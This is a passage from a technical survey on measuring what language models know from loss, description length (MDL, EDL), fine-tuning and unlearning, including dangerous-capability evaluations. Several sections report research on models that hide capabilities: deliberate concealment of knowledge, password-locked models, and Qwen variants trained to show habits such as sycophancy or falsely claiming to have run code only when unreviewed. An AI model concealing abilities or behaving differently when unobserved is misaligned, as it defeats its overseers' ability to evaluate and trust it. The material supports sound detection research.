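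Another check is whether the outputs already contain what the probe finds. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Its preference for yes over no was still stronger when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by this preference separated valid from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A probe trained on other types of argument reached 0.964. Comparing the probe only with the model's yes-or-no answers would therefore overstate how much information was missing from the outputs.

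Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 98% for valid conclusions and 90% for invalid ones. Its average loss is 1.68 bits, worse than the 1 bit of a coin toss, so the loss gap is negative. The odds of "yes" are 49 to 1 for valid conclusions and 9 to 1 for invalid ones. Dividing both odds by 21, which subtracts a constant from the log odds, changes the probabilities to 70% and 30% and lowers the loss to 0.51 bits. Temperature scaling couldn't correct the answers, because it multiplies the log odds by a positive number, which never turns a preference for "yes" into a preference for "no".

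One such constant, fitted on other types of argument, raised the accuracy of the model that Villuri and colleagues tested from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The probe's AUC exceeded that of the output probabilities by 0.076 for this model, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. When the task was to follow a long path through a grid, neither the probe (0.58) nor the outputs (0.54) did much better than chance, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge.

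The outputs were easy to correct here because the questions were yes-or-no, but no single constant would bring "Volvo Buses" to the top of a list of thousands of possible answers. The results of Gekhman and colleagues are therefore still good evidence that activations can contain information about a fact that the loss on the answer does not reveal. They show that a model can recognise a supplied answer, which is a weaker ability than producing it. Before turning to a probe, the researcher should ask the model to judge candidate answers and correct those judgements for any general bias toward yes or no.

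### Suppressed expression

A loss gap can also be small or missing because developers deliberately trained the model not to reveal information. A chat model trained not to discuss private individuals will give most of its probability to the opening words of a refusal, so its loss on a person's name will be high whether or not it learned the name in training.

Berglund and colleagues faced this problem when they tested models on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, and they suspected that training to protect privacy had contributed to the gap. They repeated the test on Llama base models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent. If no base model is available, the researcher can measure the loss on the name after the start of an answer, such as "Her son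 is".

A model can reveal that it has learned the right answers by avoiding them. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option the same probability has a loss of 2 bits. A model that has learned the answer but gives it a probability of only 1% has a loss of 6.64 bits, so the gap is −4.64 bits. A model that had not learned the answers could not single out the right one for a low probability on question after question. A researcher who noticed the pattern could take the option with the lowest probability as the answer. A large negative gap therefore deserves as much attention as a positive one.

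A model that gives each option exactly 25% leaves no such evidence. More generally, suppose that on every text a researcher might score, training makes a model's predictions identical to those of a model that never had the information. Every loss gap between the two is then zero, although their weights may differ. A model might also predict this way deliberately if it had reason to conceal the information. The researcher then has to examine the activations or train the model further, as later sections discuss for dangerous capabilities.

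### What a null result supports

A loss near the baseline supports a claim only about the format, way of asking and level of effort tested. Even simple facts can be easier to recall when a model reasons before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning narrowed GPT-5's difference between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out answers to one-step questions that are otherwise practically unreachable. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not reason in the best way for recall by default, and that further training can improve their reasoning for this purpose.

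When a model reasons before answering, averaging its losses over different lines of reasoning can make it look much more ignorant than it is. Suppose a model writes one of two lines of reasoning, each half the time. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% after the first and 0.1% after the second. The average of the two losses is 5.5 bits. But the model's overall probability of giving the right answer is the average of the two probabilities, about 25%, which corresponds to a loss of 2 bits.

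The researcher should also report how large a gap the test could have missed. If the measured gap is 0.001 bits per token with a standard error of 0.004, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.009. Over a 10,000-token document, that adds up to 90 bits, enough for three facts of 30 bits each.

A positive control checks whether the test can detect facts the model is known to have learned, such as facts added to a copy of the model by fine-tuning. If the test misses those too, its null result on the facts in question is not evidence that the model lacks them. The control facts should be as obscure as the ones under test. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from rarely visited pages, so a control based on famous facts would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

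A well-supported null result might read: "When the model was given the description and no chance to reason, its loss on the correct name was within 0.5 bits of its loss on a random name. The same test detected nine in ten of the control facts." To claim that the model does not know the name, the researcher would also need similar results when testing from name to description, when supplying candidate names, after letting the model reason, and after trying to undo any suppression. Even then, the claim would cover only the methods the researcher had tried.

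## Measure how much information fine-tuning adds

When a model's loss shows no sign of a capability, a researcher can fine-tune the model on examples of the task and see how quickly the loss falls. Fine-tuning may elicit a capability the model already had or teach it one it lacked. The loss can start and end at the same values in both cases, but the model may need different amounts of information from the examples. Researchers have tried to measure this information in bits.

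### Encoding labels while learning from them

The measurement starts from prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"). Suppose a sender has 1,000 questions with their answers, or labels, and a receiver has only the questions. Both have a copy of the same model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. The sender encodes the first label by arithmetic coding with the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that label. The receiver decodes the label, and both train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, so the sender and receiver can use the updated model for the second label, and so on.

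At the end, the receiver has the same fine-tuned model as the sender, although nobody has sent any weights. The total number of bits is the prequential minimum description length (MDL):

MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model after training on i − 1 examples, and ℓ is its loss on label yᵢ given question xᵢ. The MDL is the area under the training loss curve during the first pass through the data, so researchers can calculate it from an ordinary training log. The model predicts each label before training on it, so it can't lower the total by memorising. Further passes add nothing to the MDL because the receiver already has all the labels.

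The MDL also includes bits that learning can't eliminate. If the labels are partly random, each new label adds its entropy, so the MDL keeps growing after the model has learned everything there is to learn. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that this dependence on dataset size can reverse a comparison between representations. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from three layers of ELMo. The bottom layer had the shortest code with 461 examples (885 nats, compared with 1,009 and 1,018 for the two layers above it) but the longest with 474,838 examples.

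### Surplus and excess description length

To remove this dependence, Whitney and colleagues count only the loss above a chosen tolerance ε. They call the result the surplus description length (SDL):

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

Lᵢ is the average loss on new labels after training on i examples, and the sum runs until the loss reaches the tolerance ε. The tolerance can't be lower than the entropy of the labels given the inputs, or the sum would never stop growing. At a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the SDL was 2,765 nats for ELMo's middle layer and 7,070 for its top layer. The probe on the bottom layer never reached the tolerance, so its figure of 40,883 nats is only a lower bound.

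For most tasks nobody knows the entropy, and fine-tuning data often run out before the loss stops falling. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore subtract the loss that the finished model actually achieves on held-out labels:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

where n is the number of training labels and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. EDL, the excess description length, is the sum over all training labels of how much worse the model predicted each one than the finished model would predict a new one. It is never more than the SDL measured against the best achievable loss, apart from sampling error. A model that learns nothing has an EDL of about zero, however much there was to learn.

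Suppose two training runs on 1,000 examples both start at a loss of 2 bits per label and end at 0.5. In the fast run, the loss falls in a straight line over the first 10 examples and then stays level. In the slow run, it falls in a straight line over all 1,000.

| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap per label, before and after training | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| MDL | about 507.5 bits | about 1,250 bits |
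| Bits the finished model needs for 1,000 new labels | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| EDL | about 7.5 bits | about 750 bits |

The end-to-end loss gap is the same for both runs, but the slow run's EDL is 100 times the other's. If the loss never rises during training, the EDL is between the loss gap on one label and the loss gap on all of them, here between 1.5 and 1,500 bits. The untrained model encodes the first label, so that label contributes the full gap, and no later label can contribute more.

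We can interpret these numbers by comparison with an ideal learner. Suppose it starts out treating 1,024 possible rules as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each label. Its total loss can exceed that of someone who knew the right rule from the start by at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however many labels follow. More generally, the excess is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the probability the learner initially gave to the right rule. We would expect an excess of 7.5 bits from a learner that initially gave the right rule a probability of about 1 in 180, and an excess of 750 bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻⁷⁵⁰. Gradient descent usually wastes some information that Bayesian updating would use, so a high EDL may reflect a poor learner as well as an unfamiliar rule.

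EDL resembles the rough estimate of epiplexity described earlier, but it uses the loss on held-out labels instead of the final training loss.

### Negative values and noise

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average under two conditions. The training and test examples must come independently from the same distribution, and no training step may, on average, raise the loss on new labels. Overfitting violates the second condition. If the researcher continues the slow run for many more passes and the test loss climbs from 0.5 back to 1.4 bits, the EDL is 1,250 − 1,400 = −150 bits, although the model still predicts new labels better than it did before training. A negative EDL therefore means that the finished model predicts new labels worse than it did on average during its first pass. This is a reason to stop training when the loss on separate validation data is lowest.

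Further passes that lower the test loss will raise the EDL. If the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4 bits, the EDL rises by 100 bits in either run. For the fast run, the EDL goes from 7.5 to 107.5 bits, so the result depends heavily on a small change at the end of training.

Sampling error is multiplied in the same way. If the loss on single labels has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the sum over 1,000 training labels has a standard deviation of about 32 bits. Estimating the test loss from 1,000 other labels adds an error of the same size, which brings the combined standard deviation to about 45 bits. The slow run's 750 bits would be much larger than this error, but the fast run's 7.5 bits would be too small to distinguish from it. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting how much the EDL varies between datasets or between random orderings of one dataset. Saving the model at many points in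 training and scoring every version on the same held-out labels also helps, because differences in difficulty between labels then mostly cancel.

### Dependence on the training algorithm

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues describe a regression trained at two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. Both runs can end at the same loss, but the slower one has a higher MDL and therefore a higher EDL. The fast and slow runs in the table could be the same model trained on the same data with different settings.

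Batch size also matters because models usually train on many examples at once, so the model predicts every label in the first batch before it has learned anything. With batches of 100, the first batch alone contributes 100 × 1.5 = 150 bits of excess, so no run with this loss gap could have an EDL of 7.5 bits. Whitney and colleagues avoid this by training a new predictor from scratch for each dataset size. This takes more computation, but the loss at 10 examples then comes from a predictor that has made full use of those 10.

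A researcher who compares two models should train both the same way and repeat the comparison at several learning rates, because a rate that works well for one model may work badly for the other.

### The random-label control

If the labels have nothing to do with the questions, a model can't learn anything from them that helps with new questions. Donoway and colleagues conclude that EDL should then be zero on average. For 1,000 questions with four equally likely random answers, a model that gives each answer a 25% probability needs 2,000 bits to encode the training labels and would need the same number for 1,000 new labels. A model may still store the random labels in its weights, as in the random-string experiments described earlier, but EDL counts only what carries over to new examples.

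Their result holds only if the model starts with well-calibrated predictions. Suppose it starts overconfident, with a loss of 3 bits, and takes 100 examples to reach 2. The EDL is about 50 bits, even though the model has only learned to be less confident. The result also fails if training continues until the model has memorised the labels and begins to guess confidently on new questions. With a test loss of 5 bits, the EDL would be 2,000 − 5,000 = −3,000 bits.

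The usual way to make random labels is to shuffle the real ones among the questions. Shuffling preserves the answers' wording and overall frequencies, so the EDL of the shuffled run indicates how much of the original EDL came from learning these two features. Donoway and colleagues report that shuffling brought the EDL close to zero in their experiments.

### How EDL grows with the dataset

A single EDL value is weak evidence of whether a model was taught or elicited, so Donoway and colleagues look at how the EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. They expect it to fall steadily in elicitation and to rise at first in teaching.

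Their model of teaching is a task made up of K separate facts, each of which the model learns the first time it comes up. If knowing a fact saves Δ bits and the examples are random, then with u = n/K,

EDL / n ≈ (Δ / u) × [1 − (1 + u) e⁻ᵘ]

When a model has to learn 100 facts worth 10 bits each, the EDL after 10 examples is only 0.5 bits per example. The training labels took nearly 10 bits each to encode, but new labels would take almost as many, because most of them concern facts the model hasn't seen. The EDL per example peaks at 3.0 bits after about 179 examples, when 83% of the facts have come up, and falls to 1.0 by 1,000 examples. In elicitation, the model already knows the facts and has to learn only which kind of answer to give. Once it has learned this, more examples leave the total EDL unchanged, so the EDL per example falls in proportion to 1/n.

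Learning the format of the answers can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose every answer begins with a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", and the loss on that phrase falls from 10 bits to zero over the first 20 examples. The loss on the content of the answers falls by 1.5 bits over 1,000 examples, as in the slow run. After 20 examples, the EDL consists of 100 bits for the phrase and 0.3 bits for the content. The EDL per example then falls from 5 bits to a minimum of 0.55 at about 365 examples, and rises to 0.85 by the end. A researcher who had only 300 examples would see only the fall.

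Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format before measuring. A few worked examples in the prompt may be enough to teach the format.

EDL is also an average over the whole test distribution. A rule that lowers the loss by 10 bits on 1% of questions adds at most 0.1 bits per example to EDL. A researcher who cares about those questions should use a test set made up of them.

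### What one label can reveal

On average, a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information about the rule behind the data, because the mutual information between two variables is never greater than the entropy of either. Donoway and colleagues therefore can't be right when they write that the mutual information between a label Y and the rule h can be as large as the entropy of the rule even when the entropy of the label is small. They use this claim to argue that one label can carry many bits about the rule, and that this is why elicitation can work with very few examples.

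A particular label can carry more information if it is surprising. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a question. A "yes" label has a surprise of 3 bits and gives 3 bits of information, because it identifies the rule. A "no" label, which has a probability of 7/8, rules out one rule and gives 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, which equals the entropy of the label. A question that split the rules four against four would give more information on average, because either label would give 1 bit.

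The formal version of the claim has a related problem. It assumes that only one of m rules predicts the observed label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both assumptions hold only when there are as many possible labels as rules, in which case the label's entropy is itself log₂ m.

EDL still works as a measure despite the error, because the loss on a surprising label includes all of its surprise. If the single "yes" leads the model to predict all later labels perfectly, the EDL from that label is 3 bits. A weaker version of the explanation of elicitation also holds. A few bits that identify the right rule can lower the loss on every later label, just as a 128-bit key can determine a million bits of output.

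A single example may also contain a lot of information. A written solution of 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 bits per token supplies up to 100 bits, so researchers should report the bits as well as the number of examples. The questions can supply information too, but EDL doesn't count it because the receiver has the questions from the start. For example, a teacher might pick a question because it is the only one where the right rule gives a different answer from the other rules. A learner who understands this could identify the right rule before seeing the label.

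### Evidence that elicitation takes fewer bits

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) uses EDL to compare elicitation and teaching in several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large part of a model's best performance.

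Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that accompany their theory, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B (TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories). The EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill in another form, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured the EDL on the target task. This pre-teaching changed the task's EDL pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation, and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100.

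This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, which may differ in difficulty as well as in what the model already knows. With pre-teaching, the task stays the same, and the researcher knows the model has the skill because they taught it. But this shows only that prior knowledge lowers the EDL, and other things could lower it too.

An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters that researchers add to a frozen model. It does worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trainable parameter exceeds a threshold. According to the preview, this threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. For an elicitation task with an EDL of 1,000 bits, an adapter would therefore need at least 10,000 to 100,000 parameters to match full fine-tuning.

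The teaching threshold may reflect a limit on storage, but the elicitation threshold can't, since Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that common adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open. The thresholds are also hard to use for prediction. At 0.5 bits per parameter, whether the adapter is large enough depends on whether the task is elicitation or teaching, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

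Limiting the number of trainable parameters also limits how much information training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve across task formats, model sizes and model families.

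If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits. Anyone who has the original model and knows which parameters changed could rebuild the tuned model from those 1,600 bits, so training can't have added more information than that to the weights. This limit holds for any learning rate or batch size, and EDL provides no comparable limit.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) pushed the limit much lower by training 13 parameters (208 bits) of an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. So the amount of information a model seems to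 need depends on the training method, even when the model and task are fixed.

School mathematics would hardly fit into 208 bits, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. The researchers suggest that training may have changed only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would be consistent with Llama models needing about ten times as many parameters for the same performance.

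In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) supplied the information without any training. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafted an answer and then improved it by asking a stronger model, Claude Opus, yes-or-no questions. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, ten replies of at most 1 bit each closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on the standard benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

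The title can mislead, because the small model receives ten bits for every problem and carries nothing over to the next, so a thousand problems take up to 10,000 bits. Ten bits may also be enough to transmit the answer. Two yes-or-no replies can identify one of four options, and ten can identify one number out of 1,024. The result is evidence of latent ability only where the answer is too long to send this way, as with a computer program, or where the questions are about the method rather than the answer.

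### A latent capability or an easy task

A low EDL shows that the model needed little information from the labels to reach its final performance, but not that it already had the capability. Suppose a researcher trains a model to end every answer with the word "blue", which it has never done before, and it learns to do so after a few examples. The EDL is small, and the EDL per example falls steadily, which is the signature of elicitation. This is the case K = 1 in the model of separate facts. The rise in EDL per example at the start of teaching comes from having many things to learn, so a new capability that consists of one simple rule won't show it.

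If we treat the model as an ideal learner, a low EDL means that it gave the right rule a high probability before fine-tuning. Pretraining may have taught it the rule, or the rule may be simple enough that any competent learner would soon find it. Measuring EDL on one model can't distinguish between these explanations.

A comparison with other models can. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for hidden behaviours. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different bad habit, such as agreeing with a user's flawed reasoning. Each version showed its habit only when its instructions stated that nobody would review its answers, and each had a control that never showed the habit. Ten attempts to provoke the habits through prompts and planted text failed to distinguish the models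 from their controls.

The researchers then trained each pair on 450 open examples of the habit while updating only a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit then showed it more strongly than the control. The difference shrank when they updated too many parameters, because the control could then learn the habit too. When they updated too few, neither model learned anything. These results are consistent with the idea that a model needs less new information to express a behaviour it already has. But a grader model scored how strongly each answer showed the habit, so the experiment doesn't measure the difference in bits.

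They also compared three behaviours within one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that led it to falsely claim it had run code, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. For the false claims about code, training 5% of an adapter's parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. It produced no effect for the other two behaviours.

Comparing behaviours gives weaker evidence than comparing models, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. One of the five habits was laziness, which meant stopping partway through a list of tasks. All five models had trouble learning it from limited training, including the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often their method gives a wrong result.

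For a claim that a capability is latent, the most useful control is a model that learns about as well as the target but is known to lack the capability. An earlier checkpoint, from before the model trained on the relevant material, may work. If the EDL is 8 bits for the target and 750 for the control, the target had a head start of some kind, though the researcher should still check that it isn't just familiarity with the format. If the EDL is 8 bits for both, the task is easy, and the result doesn't show what the target already knew.

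A high EDL also needs a control, because a badly chosen learning rate can make even a latent capability look new. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes suitable models, which were trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The capability is present by design, so a locked model can serve as a positive control, like the added facts in the previous section.

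The distinction between a latent capability and one that is easy to learn is partly a matter of degree, because most capabilities combine parts that a model already has with parts it has to learn. Finding out what pretraining put into a model requires the control models, but the low EDL is enough for judging how little data it would take to produce the capability, since either kind would take little.

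## Judge claims about dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer may need to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers use loss as evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge or that an intervention has removed it. They also use fine-tuning to look for capabilities that the loss doesn't reveal. Neither method can show whether a model is dangerous without further evidence.

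### Low loss on expert text

Suppose 20 of the 500 tokens in a technical passage state the details a reader would need to act on it. One model trained on many papers from neighbouring fields, and its loss is 0.5 bits below the baseline's on each of the other 480 tokens, or 240 bits in total. A second model learned those details, and its loss is 5 bits below the baseline's on each of the 20 tokens, or 100 bits. The first model has the larger loss gap on the passage, although only the second has the hazardous knowledge.

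Studies often use a harmless subject as a stand-in for a dangerous one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medicine, and measures loss on PubMed research articles after removing the non-medical tokens. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses medicine, and measures loss on correct answers to medical questions as well as on articles. The loss on an answer doesn't depend on the style of the articles, but it still depends on how the answer is worded.

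Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge related to biological weapons with four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version of the test, they hid the options and compared the model's perplexity on each answer, adjusted for length.

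A loss difference averaged over a whole field may reveal little about the part that matters. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In their largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss on viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins also lowered the correlation between the models' predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements, by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the influenza family. The average loss gap on viral proteins would therefore be a poor guide to what a model has learned about influenza.

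### How well loss predicts task performance

Early studies disagreed about whether models with equal loss have equal skill. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed equally well at equal loss if they shared a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. If a dangerous capability has such a threshold, a model just above it would look harmless, but a small drop in loss might be enough for the capability to appear.

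Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining data determine how loss carries over to tasks, while model size, tokenizer and even major differences in architecture usually matter little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they assume that models trained on the same data to equal perplexity have the same capabilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve relating validation loss to benchmark results. For the hardest benchmarks, however, the results were losses on the correct answers, which don't establish that the models could produce those answers.

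Other studies found a weaker link between loss and task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same validation loss differed in task performance. It proposed giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular capability.

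Fine-tuning further complicates the relationship between loss and capability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed in only one pretraining setting. In three of its five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge fine-tuned models on four companies' tasks. Within one model, dataset and training recipe, lower validation loss was associated with better work, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The ranking did not carry over from one model family to another.

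Loss is therefore reasonable evidence about which of two checkpoints from one training run is more capable. It is much weaker evidence for comparing models from different developers, whose training data differ. Even if one developer's model became dangerous when its loss on virology papers fell below 0.6 bits per byte, another's might become dangerous at a different loss.

### From knowledge to action

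A model that answers expert questions correctly may still not help a person do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

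Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The group with models had numerically higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest advantage was in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain it. More people in this group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they chose to pool all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

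The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect on completing the core tasks, because so few people in either group succeeded. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. It also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. So the result is weak evidence about the danger of current models, and it applies only to novices.

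But the trial measured how much a model adds to what people can do without it, which loss can't measure. Hong and colleagues also found obstacles that a test of knowledge would miss. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Higher loss after unlearning

Unlearning methods modify a trained model to remove one capability and keep the others. A successful method should raise the loss on text about the unwanted subject, but the loss can also rise when the knowledge remains. Suppose an edit divides the probability of every medical term by 1,000 and gives the freed probability to ordinary words. The loss on each medical term rises by about 10 bits, but the model still ranks the right medical term above the wrong ones.

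Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, guard against this by recalibrating each model before measuring its loss. They add a constant to the score of each token in the vocabulary, choosing the constants that best fit the text. If a model has made medical terms less likely in general, this reverses most of the reduction, but a model that can't predict which term belongs in a sentence still has a high loss. They also plot the losses on individual tokens to check that a few extreme values don't account for the rise.

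The format of a question can matter as much as calibration. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted subject. After the deepest edits, the share of geography questions for which the models ranked the true answer first as a completion fell to between 47% and 60%. When asked whether each candidate was correct, the same models gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" every time. The facts survived even though all of these edits damaged other abilities beyond the limits the researchers had set.

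Proud and Fram also tried to remove a model's ability to write Perl programs, and ran its programs to see whether they worked. Just after the loss on correct programs crossed a threshold of 0.249 nats (0.36 bits) per token, the models had lost 76% to 93% of their original success rate with one unlearning method, but only 8% to 15% with another. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from a rise in loss how much of the skill was gone. In five runs, editing a single layer removed at least half of the skill with little damage to other abilities, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

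Researchers should measure the loss on the version of the model that people will use. Developers usually store weights as 32-bit numbers during training but often release them in a 16-bit format, which can round small changes away. In two of the Perl experiments, the rise in loss was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the models during training.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

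If a model quickly relearns a subject after unlearning, the knowledge may have survived in its weights, or the retraining data may have taught it the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separate these possibilities by dividing the removed facts into two groups, retraining the model on one, and testing it on the other. They choose facts that give no clues about each other. For example, learning when one historical event happened shouldn't reveal the year of an unrelated one.

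Let Y be the answers to the test questions, T the facts used for retraining, and W the weights after unlearning. The retrained model depends only on W, T and random choices that have nothing to do with Y. By the data processing inequality, its information about Y is at most

I(Y; W, T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; W | T)

The first term on the right is close to zero because the facts are independent. Any substantial information about the test answers must therefore come from W, so unlearning failed to remove it. Retraining can recover this information because the unlearning procedure suppressed both groups of facts in the same way.

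Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, limiting the drop in accuracy on other material to 5%. They then retrained the unlearned models on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

This percentage includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model with no information would score 25%, or 31% of the original's accuracy. A model at 88% of the original's accuracy would score about 70%. If the four answers are equally likely, Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that a score of 70% requires at least 0.64 bits of information per question. Over the 157 test questions, that is about 100 bits of information that the retraining data could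 not have supplied.

The method also needs a control to check that the two groups of facts are independent. For this, Deeb and Roger used random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on the test group after retraining on the other group. That is slightly above chance, but some excess is expected because it is the highest score from several training settings.

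They also made a harder case by teaching a model such birth years, then training it to hide some while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. However, an unlearning method could in principle hide each fact differently, so that recovering some wouldn't help recover the rest. Low accuracy after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the facts are gone than high accuracy is that they remain. Retraining also doesn't suit tests of general skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

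A similar test is to fine-tune the model on text that has nothing to do with the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles after suppressing their knowledge of biological hazards with a method called circuit breaking. The knowledge quickly returned. Models that had never trained on text about these hazards did not gain the knowledge from the same fine-tuning.

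### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

To make those models, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data. Their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance when they rated each answer without seeing the others, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, a total of 305 million tokens. But they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

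Filtering works poorly when hazardous text is hard to identify. Shilov and colleagues instead trained on all the text but confined the unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters, which they deleted afterwards. Documents labelled as hazardous could update only those parameters. Unlabelled hazardous documents also tended to update only those parameters, because the model already used them for the subject.

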